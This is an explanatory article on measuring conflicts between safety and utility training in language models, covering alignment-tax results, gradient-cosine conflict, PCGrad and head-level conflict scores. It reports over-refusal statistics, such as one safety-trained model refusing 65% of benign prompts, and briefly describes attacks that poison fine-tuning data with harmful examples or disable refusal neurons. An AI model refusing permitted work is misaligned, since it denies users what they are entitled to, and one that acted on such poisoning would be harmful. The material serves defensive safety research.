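# Measuring conflicts between training objectives, such as safety and utility, inside a model's parameters

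## What it means for training objectives to conflict inside one model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it towards several goals at once, such as solving mathematics problems, writing working code and refusing to help someone make a weapon. An *objective conflict* occurs when training a model towards one goal makes it worse at another. For example, a model that has just learned to refuse harmful requests may start making more mistakes in mathematics.

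Testing a model before and after training can reveal such a conflict in its behavior. Newer research looks for the conflict in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. Most of this work concerns safety and utility. *Safety* is how reliably a model refuses or avoids harmful output; some studies call this harmlessness. *Utility* is how well the model does ordinary tasks, though a few studies measure helpfulness to users instead.

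### The parts of a model, and how training changes them

The numbers inside a model are its *parameters*. Most of them are *weights*, multipliers that set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. The network is a stack of layers, and a typical layer has two halves. One half contains *attention heads*, parallel units that move information between positions in the text, so that a pronoun late in a sentence can draw on a name near its start. The other half is a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. A *neuron* is one unit inside the feed-forward layer, with an activity that rises and falls with the text. (Some studies use the word for a row or column of a weight matrix.)

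Training requires a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly at some objective and low when it does well. In refusal training, for instance, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to a written refusal after a harmful question. The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter: each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one parameter grew slightly. A training step moves all the parameters a short way against the gradient:

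θ ← θ − η·g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for a small step size. Each objective has its own loss, and therefore its own gradient, but all the objectives share the same θ. A step that lowers the safety loss may change weights that the model also uses for algebra. This overlap is the basic reason to suspect that a conflict might show up in the weights.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then *fine-tune* it by continuing to train it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Safety training usually happens at this stage. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less memory, freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The small dimension that B and A share, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have.

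### Scoring safety and utility

Utility is easier to score than safety. Researchers give the model benchmark questions with known answers, or programming tasks with automatic tests, and count its successes.

To measure safety, researchers usually send the model a list of harmful requests and have a second model judge the replies. The unsafe rate is the fraction of replies judged harmful. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends on many choices. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the chain can contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal. Some models also do not always reach a final answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced one for only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark. Its unsafe rate was 18.3% among the answers it gave, and would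 be 11.7% if the missing ones counted as safe. The same weights can also give different unsafe rates depending on whether reasoning is switched on. When Latif and colleagues switched it on in Qwen3 models, the measured rate rose at all four sizes, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest, although the increase in the largest fell just short of statistical significance.

The choice of test questions can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics gave harmful replies much less often than the original model on one safety benchmark, but more often on another.

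A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so careful studies count refusals of benign requests too. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety-trained reasoning models on both measures. RealSafe-R1 scored 97 out of 100 for safety but refused 65% of the benign prompts, while SafeChain scored 59 and refused 2%.

### What a trade-off looks like from outside

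Suppose a developer trains five versions of one model and tests each. The figures here are invented, and higher is better in both columns.

| Version | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 |
| B | 65 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 86 |
| D | 88 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 75 |

Versions B and D are poor choices, because C beats B on both scores and E beats D on both. Among the remaining three, A, C and E, a higher safety score always comes with a lower utility score. These three form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models for which neither score can rise without the other falling.

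A developer who had trained only A and D would report that gaining 48 points of safety meant losing 30 points of utility. Version E is slightly safer than D and loses only half as much utility. A frontier covers only the versions someone has trained, and a better training method can push it outwards, so it is weak evidence for what a model *must* give up.

### Recent measurements of the alignment tax

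The *alignment tax* is the loss of utility that comes with safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of it. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Sun, Liu and colleagues use nearly the same definition for reasoning ability, but set the tax to zero when the score goes up.

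Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the best-known recent measurement in *Safety Tax*. They took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already fine-tuned for reasoning, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, updating every weight. They did this separately with two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a flat refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long chains of thought. The reasoning score is the average over three benchmarks, AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500. The harmful score is the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training data.

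| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The earlier reasoning training had also made the model less safe, raising its harmful score from 16.70 to 60.40.

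Later results cast doubt on the claim by Huang, Hu and colleagues that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data on reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but trained a rank-1 LoRA correction instead of updating every weight. The models became about as safe as under full fine-tuning and kept reasoning scores close to the originals, with slight drops in a few cases. However, the method gave no good trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, without special reasoning training.

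The newest figures, from November 2026, show the same pattern. Sun, Liu and colleagues compared eight versions of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original averaged 65.50 on general tests and 44.03 on safety. Six versions given other kinds of safety training scored between 59.95 and 63.93 on the general tests. The version trained with their own method, which removes the part of each safety update that opposes reasoning, scored 64.82 on the general tests and 92.80 on safety. Only the original and this last version lie on the Pareto frontier, because the other six are worse than the last on both scores. The paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax is too strong. The general average fell only slightly, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell six points, which gains on other tests partly offset.

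Latif and colleagues lowered the unsafe rate of VibeThinker-3B from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer problem on a 200-problem mathematics test. This result comes from a single training run, and they used the same model as the judge in both training and testing.

### Three sources of a trade-off

A measured tax says little about its cause. At least three mechanisms can produce one, and they call for different remedies.

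Some requests put safety and utility in conflict however good the model is. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a request about an email, where a scoring model trained for harmlessness ranked a refusal on privacy grounds above an informative answer, and one trained for helpfulness ranked the informative answer higher. Suppose a model must either refuse or answer such a request, and it refuses with probability p. If safety training rewards refusal and utility training rewards an answer, the two scores on this request are p and 1 − p. They add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so neither a larger network nor a gentler training schedule can raise one score without lowering the other.

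Giving a model a wider choice of replies can reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) argues that the choice between refusing and complying is too crude for dual-use requests, where the same knowledge can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards partial answers and safe redirections. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer on dual-use requests than the earlier model o3 and considerably more helpful. Some conflict presumably remains, since a partial answer is less useful than a full one to a chemist with a legitimate purpose.

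**Competition for limited capacity.** Two compatible goals can still conflict if a model is too small to learn both. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. A model first trained on 20 fragments of text per parameter learned more Spanish without losing any English. One trained on 17,000 per parameter had almost no spare capacity, so every gain in Spanish made its English worse.

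*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes this competition in a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. Each feature is ranked by how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. A network with room for N features keeps the top N, so rare tasks are the first it fails to learn. The paper reports the same pattern in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Neither study involved safety training, so the argument that limited capacity contributes to the alignment tax rests on analogy. It is still plausible, because Marek and colleagues note that developers now train some compact models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

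**Damage from the order or path of training.** In this case, the network could do well on both goals, but training ends somewhere worse. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of human preferences, one for harmless replies and one for helpful replies. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the better reply more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no net change. Training on harmlessness first and helpfulness second gave 61.4% for harmlessness and 57.8% for helpfulness. The opposite order was worse on both, at 59.7% and 55.4%. The gaps are small, but neither incompatible demands nor a lack of room can explain them, because both orders used the same preferences and network.

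Training on both goals together often avoids such damage. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning in two successive stages gives a worse trade-off than joint training. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on four tasks with digits, one after another. The model forgot the earlier tasks each time, but it forgot none once they mixed in training examples that it had generated itself.

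Much of the 31-point tax in *Safety Tax* probably comes from this third source. Mathematics problems and harmful questions are different inputs, so the demands need not conflict, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman largely avoided the tax by training on the same data with a more restricted update. However, their models were smaller, and no single experiment cleanly separates the three sources. Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat forgetting as one important cause of the tax, but they also list others, including poorly calibrated refusals and the choice of benchmark.

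All of these findings come from training a model and then testing it, which is slow and reveals the damage only afterwards. Researchers have also tried to detect, locate and measure conflicts using only the model's parameters and some test data. They check whether the gradients of two objectives point in opposite directions, score individual attention heads for conflict, count the weights or neurons that matter to both objectives, and measure the overlap or angle between the directions in which each objective moves the model.

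## Opposed gradients as a measure of conflict

The simplest test for a conflict between safety and utility inside a model compares the gradients of their losses. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so if the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, a step that helps one objective hurts the other. Researchers call this *gradient conflict* and usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

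### Why a negative cosine signals harm

Let S be the safety loss and U the utility loss, with gradients s and u. The dot product s·u multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine:

cos(s, u) = s·u / (|s| |u|)

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The gradients conflict when the cosine is below zero.

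The sign matters because a loss is nearly a straight slope over a short distance. If the parameters move by a small amount d, the safety loss changes by about s·d. A utility step moves them by −ηu, so

S(θ − ηu) ≈ S(θ) − η(s·u)

When s·u is negative, the last term adds to the safety loss, so the utility step makes the model less safe. A safety step likewise raises the utility loss, because s·u and u·s are equal.

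This argument covers only small steps taken for one objective alone. Developers often train on both losses at once, and a joint step can lower both even when the cosine is negative. A step against s + u, the sum of the safety and utility gradients, changes the safety loss by about −η(|s|² + s·u). The safety loss therefore rises only if s·u is below −|s|², which requires the utility gradient to be longer than the safety gradient. Unless the gradients are exactly opposed or one of them is zero, some small step lowers both losses. For example, a step against s/|s| + u/|u|, which gives the two directions equal weight, changes the safety loss by about −η|s|(1 + cos) and the utility loss by about −η|u|(1 + cos). Both changes are negative for any cosine above −1.

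### Removing the part that conflicts

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2020) turned the cosine into a training method, PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each step PCGrad computes one gradient per task and checks the cosine of each pair. If it is negative, PCGrad subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other:

u′ = u − (s·u / |s|²) s

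The corrected gradient u′ is perpendicular to the safety gradient s, so a small step against u′ leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. The method does not change gradients that do not conflict.

Suppose a model with two parameters has utility gradient u = (−3, 1) and safety gradient s = (1, 1). Then s·u = −3 + 1 = −2, and the cosine is about −0.45. Since |s|² = 2, the corrected utility gradient is u′ = (−3, 1) + (1, 1) = (−2, 2). Correcting the safety gradient in the same way, with |u|² = 10, gives s′ = (1, 1) + 0.2 × (−3, 1) = (0.4, 1.2). The table gives the first-order effect of four possible steps.

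| Step against | Direction | Change in utility loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u alone | (−3, 1) | −10η | +2η |
| u + s, the plain sum | (−2, 2) | −8η | 0 |
| u′ + s′, as in PCGrad | (−1.6, 3.2) | −8η | −1.6η |
| u′ + s, correcting only u | (−1, 3) | −6η | −2η |

Here the plain sum of the gradients does not improve safety, while PCGrad does so without reducing utility. Correcting only the utility gradient favours safety even more.

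PCGrad has little theoretical support. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad is proven to converge only for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and only to a point where no small step improves both. With more tasks, PCGrad has to make its corrections in random order to work well, which the paper takes as a sign that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right.

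### Gradients of safety and utility in language models

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured the cosine in a setting where the conflict is easy to control. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a customer can slip in examples that teach the model to answer harmful requests. In the paper's default set-up, the customer's data are 1,000 examples for Gemma-3-4B, a small safety-trained model. Most are film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, and the rest pair harmful questions with harmful answers. The company holds 100 trusted examples of safe replies to harmful questions. Yi and colleagues compared the gradient from the customer's data with the gradient from the trusted examples:

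| Harmful share of the customer's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

With clean data, the gradients do not conflict, and they become steadily more opposed as the share of harmful examples grows. Most of this pattern arises because the gradient on a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients on its parts, so its dot product with the safety gradient changes linearly from the clean value to the harmful one. The measured conflict therefore comes partly from the data, because "the customer's task" has changed from classifying reviews to answering harmful questions, which directly contradicts the safety data.

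A preference dataset can fix the cosine between two objectives' gradients before training begins. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained models to write summaries that are both good and short. They used 92,858 pairs of summaries, each with one label for the better summary and one for the shorter. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary is the longer one. Training on each objective's loss raises the probability of the summary its label marks as the winner, relative to the other summary. When the two labels disagree, both losses depend on the same difference between the two summaries, but with opposite signs, so the gradients on that pair point in exactly opposite directions whatever the model's weights. When the labels agree, the gradients are identical.

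Small cosines, like those of Yi and colleagues, can be meaningful in a space with millions of dimensions. Two random directions in a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude, so −0.16 and even 0.02 are far from chance. Real relationships can also give very small values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared fine-tuning gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model's weights back to its weights before safety training. Over all parameters, the cosine was only about 0.006, even where the paper found significant correlations. In one weight matrix of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, restricting the comparison to the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most raised the average from 0.029 to 0.119. Because the cosine depends heavily on which parameters are included, figures from studies that chose different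 sets are not comparable.

The size of a negative cosine also determines how much a correction removes. At a cosine of −0.16, the part of the customer's gradient that opposes safety is 16% as long as the whole gradient, and the corrected gradient keeps almost 99% of the original length. This helps to explain why SafeGrad, the method proposed by Yi and colleagues, reduces accuracy so little even though it corrects only the customer's gradient. With 25% harmful data, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful answers to 53.8% of harmful test questions. Mixing the 100 trusted examples into the customer's data lowered this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad lowered it to 4.2%. Accuracy on film reviews was 93.9% with SafeGrad and 94.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

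Part of that gain comes from SafeGrad's loss function rather than the projection. SafeGrad replaces the usual refusal loss with one that keeps the model's whole distribution of possible replies close to the original model's. With 20% harmful data, its harmful score was 11.7% with the usual loss and 4.4% with the new one. Mixing in the trusted examples gave 32.7%, much worse than SafeGrad with either loss. The projection may not explain all of that difference either, because SafeGrad also gives the safety gradient full weight at every step, whereas customer examples outnumber the trusted ones ten to one in the mixture.

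Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, found conflict even with an ordinary task. They fine-tuned a Llama model on the same kind of film-review data and computed the dot product of the task and safety gradients during training. It was negative in "a large fraction of fine-tuning steps", though they give no percentage. This seems to contradict the cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found on clean data.

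At least two explanations could reconcile the results. First, each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so its gradient is noisy, and an average cosine near zero is compatible with negative values at nearly half the steps. Second, the safety losses differ. Gao and colleagues want a model that still refuses harmful requests after an attacker has switched off the neurons most involved in refusal. Their safety loss therefore adds a penalty for failing to refuse with those neurons disabled, and another when disabling them changes the model's replies. Reducing these penalties requires a larger change to the network than preserving existing behaviour does, so it may plausibly conflict with the task more often. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

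When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of the two at random and corrects only that one, so that the same objective's gradient is not corrected every time. Llama's accuracy on film reviews was 92% with the defence and 93% without it, while the success rate of the neuron attack fell from 89% to 4%. Other methods, including Sun, Liu and colleagues' method, apply the projection to the safety update to protect capabilities.

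### Testing the measure on a single parameter

A model with one parameter, w, shows the main weaknesses of the cosine. Let one objective have the loss (w − 1)² and the other (w + 1)². The first is best at w = 1 and the second at w = −1, so the objectives are incompatible. Their gradients are 2(w − 1) and 2(w + 1). With only one parameter, the cosine is 1 if the gradients have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.

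| w | First gradient | Second gradient | Cosine | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | undefined | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

At w = 5 the gradients point in the same direction, because reducing w lowers both losses. At w = 0 they point in opposite directions, even though the objectives are the same and both losses are far lower. The cosine therefore describes two objectives only at one setting of the parameters. A researcher who measured it early in training would report complete agreement, even though no value of w can satisfy both objectives.

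If the second optimum moves from −1 to 1.001, the losses become (w − 1)² and (w − 1.001)². Anywhere between 1 and 1.001, the gradients still point in opposite directions and their cosine is still −1. But at the midpoint each loss is only 0.00000025, four million times smaller than the loss of 1 in the first example. A developer would not notice such a trade-off. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, so it does not show how large the trade-off is.

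Adding the lengths back would only partly help. At the midpoint between the optima, a gradient of length 2 can occur with a loss of 1, as in the first example, or with a loss of 0.01, if the curves are a hundred times steeper and the optima only 0.02 apart. Estimating the unavoidable loss also requires the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes.

In the first example, PCGrad also has the odd property that its end point depends on where training starts. Suppose training starts at w = 5 and takes small steps. The gradients agree until w falls just below 1, where they become exactly opposed. The projection then removes both entirely and training stops, with the first loss near 0 and the second near 4. Starting from w = −5, PCGrad would stop near −1 with the losses reversed. Ordinary training on the sum would continue to w = 0 in both cases, where both losses are 1. All three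 end points lie on the Pareto frontier, but they are different compromises between the two losses.

### Conflict at the best possible compromise

In the first example, every value of w from −1 to 1 is Pareto-optimal. The gradients are exactly opposed between the two ends, and one of them is zero at each end. More generally, at any Pareto-optimal point of smooth losses, the gradients are exactly opposed or at least one is zero, as long as the parameters can move in every direction. If neither gradient were zero and the two were not exactly opposed, the equal-weight step described earlier would lower both losses, so the point would not be Pareto-optimal.

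Chen and colleagues state that, for any number of objectives, some weighted sum of the gradients must be zero at a Pareto-optimal point, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For two objectives with safety gradient s, utility gradient u and a weight λ on safety, this means λs = −(1 − λ)u. If λ is 0 or 1, one gradient must be zero. Otherwise, each gradient is a negative multiple of the other.

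A developer should therefore expect fully opposed gradients in a perfectly trained model whose objectives differ at all, even if their optima are as close as 1 and 1.001. Full opposition shows that small steps can no longer improve both objectives, but not that the compromise makes either one much worse. It also doesn't prove that the model is on the frontier, since a network's loss can have many local minima and a better compromise may lie at another one.

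Real measurements stay far from this limit. The cosine of −0.16 in *SafeGrad* came from the most contradictory data in the experiment, and even there some small step would have lowered both losses on the examples measured. Under conflict, a small step directly against one gradient does harm the other objective, but many other steps are available, so the paper's statement that a step that improves one objective "will necessarily harm the other" is too strong.

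### Gradient conflict and final performance

If gradient conflict caused lasting damage, models trained with more of it should end up worse. Researchers tested this prediction, mostly on image classifiers and small language models, in *multi-task learning*, which trains one network on several tasks at once. These older studies did not involve safety training, but they measured conflict with the same cosine.

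In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on one style of picture, such as paintings, with other styles as helper tasks. From the same point partway through training, they took single steps with different helper gradients and compared the cosine with the change in accuracy on held-out images. The two were not strongly correlated, and accuracy sometimes fell more when the gradients agreed closely. Their clearest counterexample is weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Its gradient often conflicts with the task's gradient, but it can improve accuracy by making the network less likely to memorise its training examples.

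The expansion in the small-step argument predicts the loss on the data that produced the gradients, but developers care about performance on new questions. A conflicting gradient, such as the one from weight decay, can raise the loss on that data and still improve performance on new questions.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, found the same gap in a more systematic test. They trained each of three image-classification tasks alongside randomly chosen sets of other tasks, for a total of 2 to 20 tasks at a time. More gradient conflict was associated with less smooth training on several technical measures, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on test images. For one of the three tasks, recognising kinds of fish, the set of companion tasks with the most gradient conflict gave the highest accuracy.

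Conflict tends to grow as training succeeds. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) measured the share of task pairs that conflicted throughout training and often found more near the end, while the loss was still falling. In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) found that the cosines between task gradients fell during training in T5, an early language model. When they removed the short labels identifying each task, the gradients conflicted slightly less towards the end, but the model scored lower on all nine test sets.

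Royer and colleagues also examined what affects the amount of conflict. On one image benchmark, its variance across learning rates (the step size η) was about 27 times its variance across network widths, even though larger networks benefited more from joint training. This is a serious weakness in using the cosine to explain an alignment tax, because competition for limited capacity is one possible cause of the tax, and here the cosine hardly changed with capacity.

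Removing conflict between gradients did not reliably improve accuracy. Royer and colleagues trained a small network on six styles of image and got an average accuracy of 42.8% with PCGrad, which removes this conflict, and 46.8% by averaging the losses. On a benchmark of face attributes, both methods scored about 91.2%. The first comparison is somewhat unfair, since PCGrad was not designed for one task across several kinds of image.

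The best evidence for correcting conflicts in language models comes from Chen and colleagues. They adapted a successor to PCGrad that searches near the weighted average of the gradients for the step that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. They also limited how far the correction can favour an objective the user gave little weight. In both a Qwen and a Llama model, this gave a better frontier between quality and brevity in summaries than plain weighting did. In tests of harmlessness against helpfulness, a judge model preferred the new method's answers in most comparisons with rival methods, but in several others it preferred them in fewer than half of the cases. These results support the training method, but they do not show that a developer could use the amount of conflict to predict how large the final trade-off will be.

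### Gradients from different examples

Zhang and Cheng offer a reason for some of these disappointing results in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026). They trained networks to predict several properties of a molecule at once, such as different side effects of a drug. For each pair of properties, they compared the cosine between the gradients with the correlation between the properties across molecules.

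In a dataset of 1,427 drugs, each labeled for all 27 side effects, the cosines had a correlation of 0.94 with the real relationships between tasks. Zhang and Cheng then split the drugs so that the tasks shared fewer and fewer molecules. When two tasks shared less than about 30% of their molecules, the correlation fell below 0.25 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Above 40% overlap, it was consistently over 0.65. With little overlap, the gradients mostly reflected which molecules each task used rather than how the tasks were related.

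The overlap threshold is probably not a universal constant. One dataset in the same study had an average overlap of only about 20% and still gave a correlation of 0.67, which the researchers attribute to the pairs of tasks within it that shared more molecules. But low overlap is still a concern for language models, because safety and utility data usually share no examples. One gradient comes from harmful questions and the other from mathematics problems or film reviews. A cosine of 0.02 between them may show that the objectives are compatible, or only that the two kinds of text affect the network in different ways. In *SafeGrad*, the clear opposition appeared once the customer's data contained the same kind of harmful question as the safety data.

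When two tasks shared enough molecules, the cosine between their gradients correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of training them together. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average from joint training, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. Researchers could do the same with language models by computing both losses on the same prompts, for instance with one label for the safer reply and another for the more helpful one. Preference datasets with both labels exist, but they measure helpfulness to users, so comparing gradients on them would not explain why safety training lowers mathematics scores.

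### Conflict in one part of the network

All these results leave open the possibility that conflict matters in particular parts of the network. The dot product of two gradients is a sum over all parameters, so agreement in one part can hide opposition in another. For example, if a network has 100 parts and the gradients have equal length everywhere, a cosine of −0.9 in 10 parts and 0.1 in the other 90 gives a cosine of exactly zero for the whole network. A developer who looked only at that total would miss the strong conflict in the 10 parts.

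Some evidence suggests that conflict is uneven across the network. Royer and colleagues found that it behaves differently from layer to layer, and *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes the cosine separately for every attention head. A local cosine is still measured at one setting of the parameters, depends on the data, and ignores the size of the trade-off. To be useful, it would have to identify parts of the network where training for safety actually does more damage to utility.

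## Conflict scores for single attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify, before safety training starts, the parts of a network where it would most damage utility. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), gives each attention head a conflict score and then trains only the heads with the lowest scores. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, they conclude that the lost utility, or alignment tax, comes mainly from changing a small group of high-conflict heads. If so, developers could avoid much of the loss by not training those heads.

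### How CAST scores a head

CAST computes the safety gradient s and the utility gradient u for one head's own weights, and converts their cosine into a number between 0 and 1:

O = (1 − cos(s, u)) / 2

The safety gradient comes from 500 harmful requests and the utility gradient from 500 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. O is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are exactly opposed.

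Opposed gradients matter little in a head that the model hardly uses. CAST therefore switches each head off (an *ablation*) and records how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change, whether up or down. It ranks all the heads on each change, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and combines the two ranks:

S = exp(utility rank − safety rank)

S is above 1 for a head that matters more to utility than to safety, and below 1 for a head that matters more to safety. The conflict score is C = O·S.

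Suppose a head has a cosine of −0.2, so O = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Suppose also that, when heads are switched off one at a time, this one changes MMLU accuracy more than 90% of the others do, and changes the refusal rate more than 30% of them do. Then S = exp(0.9 − 0.3) = 1.82 and C = 0.6 × 1.82 = 1.09. The table compares this head with four other invented heads.

| Head | Cosine | O | Utility rank | Safety rank | S | C |
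|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A head can get a high score even if its gradients don't conflict, because O falls to zero only when the gradients point in exactly the same direction. Head 3's gradients agree, yet its score is more than twice that of head 2, whose gradients conflict. Cai and colleagues nevertheless describe the product as a soft gate that filters out heads without gradient conflict.

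Heads 4 and 5 get the same score, although the model depends heavily on head 4 for both objectives and does not need head 5 for either. Real models contain heads like head 4. Bair, Xu and colleagues found that switching off a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics and 38 points on general tests, and the model often repeated itself (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, 2026). The damaged model presumably no longer refuses normally either, so both ranks would be close to 1 and S would be unremarkable.

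CAST also does not account for whether switching a head off makes the model better or worse. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) found sets of up to three heads whose removal raised accuracy in models of about 3 billion parameters. In the most striking case, arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. CAST would tend to give such heads a high utility rank and protect them from training, even though changing them might help.

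The published averages of S also do not fit its formula. The two ranks have the same average, so their differences must average zero over all the heads, and the quarter of heads with the lowest S should average below 1. But in Llama the four quarters average 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13, from highest to lowest. These figures are close to the averages of exp(r) for a single rank r spread evenly from 0 to 1, which are 2.41, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14. The score Cai and colleagues tested therefore seems to differ from the one they defined. Perhaps they ranked the differences again before taking the exponential, or used the utility rank alone.

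### Training a quarter of the heads at a time

Knowing that a head matters to a behaviour is not enough to predict what happens when training changes that head. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, estimated which layers of a language model stored each of 652 facts, then tried to overwrite the facts by editing various layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the estimate of where the fact was stored raised this only to 94.8%.

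Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by training the heads they had scored. They sorted each model's heads by C, divided them into four equal groups and trained one group at a time, with every other weight frozen. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each of its groups contains 256. In the main experiment they used rank-32 LoRA to train only the query matrices, which determine what each head looks for in the text. They trained on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half benign ones, and averaged the results over three runs.

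Utility here is the average accuracy on MMLU, CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder mathematics). Safety is the average share of harmful prompts that the model resists on three benchmarks. These benchmarks contain no benign prompts, so refusing too readily does not lower a model's safety score.

| Heads trained | Llama utility | Llama safety | Qwen utility | Qwen safety | Mistral utility | Mistral safety |
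|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

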